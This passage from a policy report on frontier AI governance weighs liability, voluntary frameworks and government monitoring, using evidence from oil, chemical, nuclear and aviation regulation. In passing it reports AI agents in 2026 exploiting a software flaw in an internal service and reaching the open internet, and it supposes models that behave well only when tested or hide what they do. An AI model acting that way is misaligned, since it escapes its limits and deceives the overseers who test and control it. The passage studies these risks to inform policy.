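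OpenAI made one report at the time. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about the flaw its agents had used. If officials had received the same message, they might well have filed it as an ordinary software fault.

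## Evidence from other hazardous industries

The AI breaches of 2026 are too few to show whether liability, published commitments or inspections make developers safer. Researchers can measure these effects in older industries, where leaks, emissions and injuries are frequent enough to compare. That kind of evidence may never exist for the worst AI harms. Suppose five developers each run the 1% yearly risk of disaster in the worked example. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 61%, or about 78% if all five take the precaution that halves the risk. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the precaution worked.

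The older industries also differed from frontier AI in that they mostly knew how to operate safely. Drillers knew how to seal a well, and factory owners knew that a guard on a saw prevents injuries. Both differences affect how much a government can conclude about frontier AI from the studies below.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil or gas well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep methane and dirty water from escaping. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A small company can sell the last of the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond or similar insurance, which covers the cost if the producer doesn't pay. Insurers base the price on a driller's finances and safety record,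 as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) asked whether the law changed who drilled in Texas and how carefully. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so no company could pick a late one. In any month of that year, Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had bonds with the output of similar companies without them.

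Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the rule reduced the number of orphan wells per lease left by departing companies by 65%, violations of water-protection rules by about 25%, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, by 69%. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by only about 5%. An extra 5% to 7% of producers, most of them small, left the industry in the year the rule took effect, and larger companies with better records took over much of their production.

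The comparison between companies with and without bonds is strong, but it covers only output. The figure for blowouts compares the whole state before and after the law, so something other than the law could have contributed to the fall. Boomhower found a 51% fall in blowouts when using Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison. Some of the companies that left may have been safe, because the price of a bond covers the insurer's expenses as well as the expected damage.

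The Texas result is good evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy lets them avoid paying for the damage they cause, and that should hold for AI developers too. Large drillers hardly changed their behaviour, presumably because they could already afford to plug their wells. Many AI developers would be in the small drillers' position if they caused $100 billion of harm. Trout would expect insurance to help most with accidents like these, which hurt outsiders. A company already has a commercial reason to fix a product that hurts its buyers.

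The remedy is harder to apply to AI. Insurers in Texas could look up a driller's violations and knew roughly what plugging a well would cost, while insurers of AI developers have no comparable records or cost estimates for a catastrophe. But Texas got results without full cover. Its bonds provide $2 for each foot of well, while plugging costs about $16 a foot on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. A small bond can still keep out a reckless company if the insurer knows enough to refuse to cover that company. This supports Trout's case for a $2 billion policy, which would cover only 2% of the harm in the worked example.

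Small bonds also left much of the problem unsolved. Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Large companies can avoid the cost of plugging old wells by selling them to small companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had not. An AI developer could try something similar by putting its riskiest training into a subsidiary with few assets, so a law on insurance or liability would need to apply to the parent company.

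### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the programme did not require outside checks. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members said it relied on persuasion without the threat of punishment.

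In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the annual reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

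They found no sign that the programme helped. Companies with worse emissions than others of their size and type were more likely to belong, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than two for members. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress that had little to do with its membership.

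The study doesn't establish that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, members still did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. That comparison depends on the fairly few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox could not measure whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, which they considered too rare to indicate much about a company's performance.

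The industry later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King has since concluded that successful programmes usually have some threat behind them, from government or campaigners, and an impartial check on compliance, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

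This finding probably applies to voluntary AI safety frameworks too, because AI developers also write general commitments, judge their own compliance and benefit from looking responsible whether or not they are. AI developers do face more scrutiny, since they are a handful of famous companies rather than 160 chemical producers, and a few of their promises are specific enough for outsiders to catch a breach, as the Midas Project claims to have done with OpenAI. But AI has no equivalent of the emissions reports, which covered members and non-members alike, so nobody could repeat this study on AI developers today. A legislature could make such a study possible by requiring every developer to count the same kinds of incident in the same way, and having the totals published.

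### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Large polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 factories.

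About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of these factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. The researchers also commissioned independent measurements at factories in both groups to check whether the auditors' reports were true.

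Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Even if every violation they reported was real, more than half of the factories with clean reports were breaking the limit, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by a moderate amount, 0.21 standard deviations on average.

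The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. It also took place where false reports were routine and cheap. A large audit firm with a reputation to protect might be more honest than Gujarat's auditors.

The lesson about incentives should apply well to AI, because it depends on who can fire the auditor rather than on anything specific to pollution. California could charge developers a fee, choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Under SB 813 and the White House Accord, developers still choose their own auditors, which is the part of the old Gujarat system most likely to cause problems.

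The pollution result is less certain to apply to AI. An honest auditor in Gujarat only had to put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest AI auditors could test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. Paying them independently would remove a reason to lie, but they might still miss the problem. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. With only a few available, the same ones would keep returning to the same companies.

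### Inspections that worked and inspections that did little

California's workplace safety agency used to randomly select some businesses for inspection from lists of those in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the selection was random, the inspected workplaces were not simply the worst ones or those that had just had an accident.

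Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put companies out of business. The study covered single-site firms in high-hazard industries, so a large company might respond differently. It also measured only the effect of an actual visit. The uninspected workplaces knew they might be inspected later, and any extra care they took for that reason would make the measured effect smaller.

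More inspections do not always help much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran another experiment with the Gujarat regulator, on 960 factories. They doubled the inspection rate at about half of them and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories obeyed the pollution rules only slightly more often than the others.

The researchers think poor targeting was mainly to blame. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections, and the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as random ones. This estimate depends on a mathematical model of the regulator's behaviour, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found the regulator had poor information about pollution and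 could have done better with improved monitoring.

A frontier AI regulator would have few companies to inspect, but it would still have to decide which training runs, logs and internal models to examine. The Gujarat result is a reason to let inspectors follow up tips and odd test results. Some random checks are still worthwhile, because a developer could learn to avoid whatever usually attracts attention. Random checks would also make it harder for an administration to single out a company it disliked, which is a concern after Washington's treatment of Anthropic in June.

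It would be wrong to expect similar inspections to reduce AI catastrophes by 9.4%, because inspectors in California knew what a dangerous workplace looked like and how to fix it. An inspector at an AI developer could catch familiar failures, such as an open route to the internet or an alarm that nobody answered, both of which contributed to the breaches of 2026. But inspectors may not know what to check for when nobody yet understands the danger.

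### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors work at the plant every day, watching the control room and reading maintenance records, and they can go anywhere on the site without an appointment. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to its staff.

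The industry also reviews its own plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced teams to review each plant and keeps its ratings confidential. King and Lenox draw on work by the political scientist Joseph Rees to contrast INPO with Responsible Care. Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and he described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

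The evidence that resident inspectors and INPO reviews made plants safer is weaker than the evidence from California, because neither was assigned at random and much else changed after Three Mile Island. Inspectors and reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the coolant. The leak had lasted for years, with resident inspectors on site. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of awkward safety information behind formal compliance.

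Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. Resident inspectors at an AI developer would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, except that the company could not send them away. Their work would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, because a nuclear plant changes slowly and inspectors can check it against detailed licence conditions.

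INPO would be harder to copy. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies with regulated prices when they created it, so they could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers would be sharing theirs with rivals. They also have no regulator equivalent to the NRC, and without one, a confidential industry review would look much like Responsible Care.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

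In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The US House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) found that important FAA officials did not know about the change and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It also cites a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

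One disaster is not enough to show that delegation is generally unsafe, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's strict documentation and outside validation as a model for AI. Those methods work only if the documents are kept up to date with the design, and the documents for MCAS were not.

Delegating safety testing to developers is riskier in AI than in aviation. The FAA had detailed standards, long experience of how aircraft fail and the power to refuse a certificate, yet it lost track of one important piece of software. An AI regulator that left testing to developers would start with fewer standards and oversee a product that changes faster. It could reduce the risk by requiring developers to report any substantial change to a model after a test, and by giving employees who test models a protected way to contact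 officials directly.

Better information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

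## The safety trade-offs in choosing between the three

A government that monitors AI training could see a danger and still fail to act, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. One that relies on lawsuits or company promises is more likely to fail because it learns too little about the danger and learns it too late. The table compares the three approaches on the four questions used throughout this report, how each is most likely to fail, and what harm remains.

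| | Liability | Voluntary safety frameworks | Direct monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government learns | How a particular harm happened and what the developer did about the risk | What the developer promises and chooses to report | How much computing a run uses and, with deeper access, how the developer trains the model and what it can do |
| When it learns this | Usually months or years after the harm | Sometimes before release, sometimes long after an incident | During training, if access starts then |
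| Who has checked it | Opposing lawyers and experts, if the case gets that far | Mostly the developer | The government's own staff or agents |
| What the government can do next | Sue, or leave victims to seek damages | Ask questions, criticise or propose a law | Halt the run or the release, if a law allows it |
| Most likely failure | The developer can't pay, or nobody can prove the cause | The developer changes a promise that has become expensive | Officials miss the danger, or see it and don't act |
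| Harm that remains | Catastrophes, and harms that nobody can trace | Harms that cost too much to prevent while rivals race | Dangers that no test reveals, and runs that nobody finds |

### What a fine adds to the threat of damages

The developer with $40 billion in assets skips the $300 million precaution because it reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by only $200 million a year. If a law requires the precaution and fines any developer that skips it, the developer will comply when the yearly chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the $100 million difference. Officials can collect the fine before any disaster, while the developer still has the money to pay it.

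California's fines are far too small to close this gap. Even if one violation of SB 53 were certain to be detected, the maximum fine of $1 million would close only a hundredth of it. The maximum applies to each violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). If a court counted each day without the precaution as a separate violation, the maximum would be $365 million a year, and a detection rate above about 27% would be enough to close the gap. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and SB 53 would require the precaution only if the developer had promised it in its own framework.

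The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would, in theory, be a much better deterrent. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would risk $1.5 billion, so it would comply once the chance of detection passed about 7%. Fairly light inspection might achieve that. But if the European Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed two-thirds. For any company with less than about $3.3 billion in revenue, even the maximum fine is smaller than the $100 million gained by not complying, so no amount of inspection would be enough. A newcomer with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model while its revenue was still that low.

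Managers who underestimate the danger will take the precaution only if the chance of detection is higher. If they believe the yearly risk is 0.4%, they expect the precaution to save only $80 million in damages, so the chance of detection has to exceed about 15%.

The calculation treats that chance as fixed, although a developer can spend money on hiding what it does. It also assumes that officials know which precaution to require and can recognise when a developer has skipped it. In the example, even full compliance leaves $500 million a year in expected harm. A fine for omitting a known precaution also gives nobody an incentive to invent a better one, which was Weil's main reason for wanting strict liability.

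### Safety rules before harm and liability after it

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson show that a company facing a possible negligence suit may take too little care or too much if it is unsure what standard the court will apply. A safety rule that applies before any harm occurs can correct a shortfall in care. When a government uses both, the best rule typically requires less care than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit still pushes companies past the minimum.

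Suppose a developer could pay for the whole $100 billion, and courts would find it negligent 40% of the time if it had skipped the precaution and 30% of the time if it had bought it. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay $400 million a year in damages. With it, the developer expects to pay $450 million, made up of $300 million for the precaution and $150 million in damages, so it skips the precaution. A rule requiring the precaution fixes this shortfall, and the regulator doesn't have to decide what else reasonable care might include.

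No court has yet decided what care a developer should take in a training run. A regulator could begin with a short list of precautions, such as keeping agents off the open internet and making someone responsible for answering alarms, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make developers take further care. But that threat is weakest for harms that the developer could never pay for, so it would be a mistake to set low standards for those harms in the expectation that the courts will make up the difference.

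*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes great uncertainty about how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders, and a limit on what developers can pay. In that setting, neither compulsory testing nor a regulator's approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. Compulsory testing combined with developer liability comes close, even with that limit, if tests are cheap.

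A variation on the worked example shows why combining testing with liability helps. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, while the other nine are harmless. The average risk is 1%, so the developer, which has $40 billion, expects to pay $400 million per model. If each model earns $600 million, the developer releases them all. Once a test identifies the flawed model, the developer expects that model to cost it $4 billion and holds it back, even though it could pay for only 40% of the damage. With testing but no liability, the developer would know about the flaw but have no financial reason to hold the model back.

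A developer that believed these figures would pay $50 million for a test that would save it an average of $340 million per model. But if its managers thought that only one model in a hundred had the flaw, they would expect the test to save only $34 million and would skip it. Compulsory testing therefore matters most for developers that underestimate the risk.

The economic case for combining testing with liability is good, but it depends on a test that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If every model carried the same 1% risk, even a perfect test would give the developer no reason to hold any of them back. A dangerous model would also pass if it behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

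Some legislators want such a combination. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so states would lose powers they already have, while the federal government might not use the ones it gains.

### What a government accepts with each choice

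A government that relies on liability or voluntary frameworks accepts that it may learn of problems late, as Australia did, and that a developer may withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did. In the worked example, $60 billion of the harm would also go uncompensated. In return, the government delays few useful models, holds few secrets that a thief could steal, and avoids creating a power that a later administration could abuse.

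Liability also has drawbacks when it works. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. Ball also worries that juries with no expertise in AI would set the first AI safety standards, on whatever subjects the early cases raised.

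He would not make developers liable for their customers' crimes, because telephone and electricity companies are not liable for theirs. The comparison has some force, since people will use AI for almost everything. But a developer can train its model to refuse many dangerous requests, as OpenAI did with Astra, whereas a telephone company can't tell a fraudulent call from an honest one.

Direct monitoring can create false confidence. Suppose monitoring halves the chance that a model causes a disaster, but banks and power companies are so reassured that they give the model twice as much to control. If a failure then does twice the damage, the expected harm is the same as before. An agency can also come to share the views of the companies it inspects, particularly when it recruits from them and its staff hope to return. Giving inspectors access to a model also makes it easier to steal.

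Ball's strongest objection is to monitoring through the chips. He argues that a mechanism that examined every computation for misuse would at least be a government-mandated security flaw, and at worst would let officials watch all AI computing. He points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. He also expects such chips to drive some users into an underground market, since people can already run fairly capable models on their own hardware.

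The privacy objection is much weaker against other methods. A power meter on a building doesn't show what customers ask a model, and a government tester at one of five developers does not touch anybody else's computer. A government could start with these methods and leave the chips alone, but it would still have to resist expanding the system. Ball describes how American export controls grew within about two years from a narrow list of products for China to rules covering advanced chips and models around the world, because buyers kept finding ways round them.

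Monitoring can also delay useful models. If a new model would bring the public $6 billion in benefits a year, holding it back for a 30-day review costs the public about $500 million. That is as much as the precaution in the worked example saves society in a year, before subtracting what the precaution costs. Testers can avoid much of this delay by working alongside the developer during training, because they can then finish most of the review before the model is ready. This is another reason to prefer early access over a long inspection at the end.

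Strict rules could push development abroad, though how much would move is hard to predict. Suppose monitoring halves the risk from training at home, and any training that leaves becomes twice as dangerous as it was at home before monitoring. If a fifth of it left, total risk would fall by 20% instead of 50%. If a third left, the benefit would disappear. A developer can't easily move 100,000 chips and thousands of engineers, and the EU avoids part of the problem by regulating the models companies sell in Europe, wherever they trained them. But foreign rivals are already abroad, and Ball expects that tighter controls on American chips would give other countries more reason to build their own.

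### Shields for developers who accept oversight

A legislature can offer developers protection from lawsuits if they accept checks beforehand. In Ball's version, a government commission licenses private bodies that set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that choose to take part and earn a certificate are protected from tort claims over harm caused by their customers' misuse, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

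A developer would still be liable for what its models did while it was using them itself, so the shield would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The commission could discourage companies from choosing the most lenient auditor by revoking that auditor's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients at once. That might work, but the commission might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

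The trade could improve safety in the worked example. If misuse accounts for 70% of the risk, a certified developer that buys the precaution expects to pay $60 million in damages, or $360 million in all. With neither the certificate nor the precaution, it would expect to pay $400 million, so it accepts the trade. The trade improves safety only if misuse makes up more than half of the risk and the auditor requires the precaution. If courts already excuse developers for most crimes by their customers, the liability shield is worth less and fewer developers would pay for it.

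Victims of misuse would lose claims they might have won. Ball suggests ways to soften this, including limiting the full liability shield to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that size, the law could only presume that the developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection. Either way, the developer could still be held liable for the largest harms, which would preserve some of the deterrent where it matters most.

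California considered a similar deal and dropped it. A state Senate analysis of SB 813 names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. The law firm Pillsbury described the original proposal as a "certification shield" that would have given developers a defence against certain civil claims.

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have given developers much more protection from liability while requiring much less of them. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did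 it.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Several leading developers had already agreed to federal testing without any such reward.

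In the worked example, a developer that met these conditions would expect to pay nothing for a disaster covered by the bill, whether or not it took the precaution. It would lose the shield if it broke its own protocol, but it could leave the precaution out of the protocol. The bill would also have created an odd threshold, where a careless developer whose model committed crimes without human intervention could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion. Insurers would have had less reason to inspect developers, because they would no longer have to pay for the worst outcomes.

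OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). That slightly overstates the case, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for recklessness, but he was right about the harms that matter most here. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, with no vote recorded (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later step.

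Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to Greenberg Traurig, so a victim cannot sue under it over a missing audit. But Illinois got its audits without giving developers the liability shield in SB 3444. A legislature should be reluctant to give up liability in exchange for documents or access that it could require by law.

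### What the main camps want

The Trump administration wants companies to police themselves and objects to slowing them down. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 12 October that the industry "bears a lot of responsibility" for releasing safe products. According to MeriTalk, he sees existing product-liability law as part of the answer. He also said "we're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies" and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance.

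Kupor argues against a slowdown on the grounds that other countries would carry on. This is a serious objection to an American pause, but a weaker one to inspecting American training runs, because inspections need not stop the runs. The administration has also gone well beyond self-policing when it wanted to, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The administration has few tools designed for the job. Its Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force started work in October with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It may let the companies create their own body to set safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines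 priorities for White House AI task force*). Without a regulator behind it, such a body might have little more effect than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The administration's position could still change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

Senator Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, thinks self-policing can't work because there is "just too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". According to MeriTalk, he argues that careful companies risk falling behind unless everyone has to follow the same rules. The companies have said much the same about their own pauses. Many voters seem to agree with him. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

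The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours preparing for stronger measures but not adopting them yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI that automates AI research. They want policies that would have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if that danger never appeared. They also want policies to avoid penalising the more cautious developers or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

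Their recommendations include helping the government understand automated research and speeding up work on verification technology. They would let companies share most scientific information voluntarily, but they want Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage risks. If slowing down became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation and give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They are not yet sure that the benefits of doing so would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

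Preparation is sensible for a government that is unsure how dangerous AI will become. Better verification technology takes years to build and would be useful under almost any later policy. But a government that had only prepared would still have to pass laws before it could act, possibly during an emergency.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider a light-touch approach "extremely unsafe". They expect companies to keep racing and to release models that could help people make biological weapons, which they think are much easier to use than to defend against. They also expect developers to build systems they don't know how to control. They think the approach would not last anyway, because governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily important.

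Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures. They rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high under light-touch policy and low under an internationally agreed halt. They acknowledge that light-touch policy would bring economic benefits sooner and provoke other countries less, and that a halt would be difficult to arrange and might need to last for decades. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but anyone who shared their view that the present course is likely to lead to human extinction could hardly consider liability an adequate response.

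### The beliefs that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether warnings will come before a catastrophe. If survivable accidents come first, courts can learn from them, insurers can adjust their prices, and a government that has prepared can act. The breaches of 2026 are some evidence for this view, because they did limited damage and companies and legislators responded. But a warning helps only if people notice it and act on it. If four in five catastrophes came after a warning, and officials noticed half of those warnings in time and acted on half of the ones they noticed, waiting for warnings would prevent only one catastrophe in five. It would prevent fewer still if models became better at hiding what they were doing.

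People also disagree about how fast capabilities will grow. Fist and colleagues say AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, they would grow about twelvefold during the SAFE Act's 18-month delay and double twelve times during a five-year lawsuit. The trend may not last that long. If it slows, courts and standards bodies will have time to catch up, and strict rules adopted now may delay useful models for little benefit.

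Ball also expects rapid progress but concludes that government agencies are too slow to keep up, so fast growth doesn't automatically favour government monitoring. He points to the office that enforces American export controls on chips, which had bipartisan support but lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. This is a good reason to doubt that Congress would fund a monitoring agency properly, but a less convincing reason to rely on private auditors, who would still need a competent public body to license them and catch the careless ones.

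The choice also depends on how far people trust officials with the power to halt a model. Suppose monitoring leads each of five developers to buy the precaution, saving society $500 million a year per developer. Subtracting $300 million for the precaution and $20 million for a fifth of a $100 million agency leaves a gain of $180 million. In the earlier example, a week's pause while rivals continued cost about $230 million, so a wrongful three-week halt would cost a developer about $700 million. One such halt per developer every four years would cancel nearly all the gain. The cost to society would be smaller, because some of the developer's loss would be its rivals' profit. But the calculation leaves out the damage to political freedom if companies learn that they can lose their best model for criticising the government.
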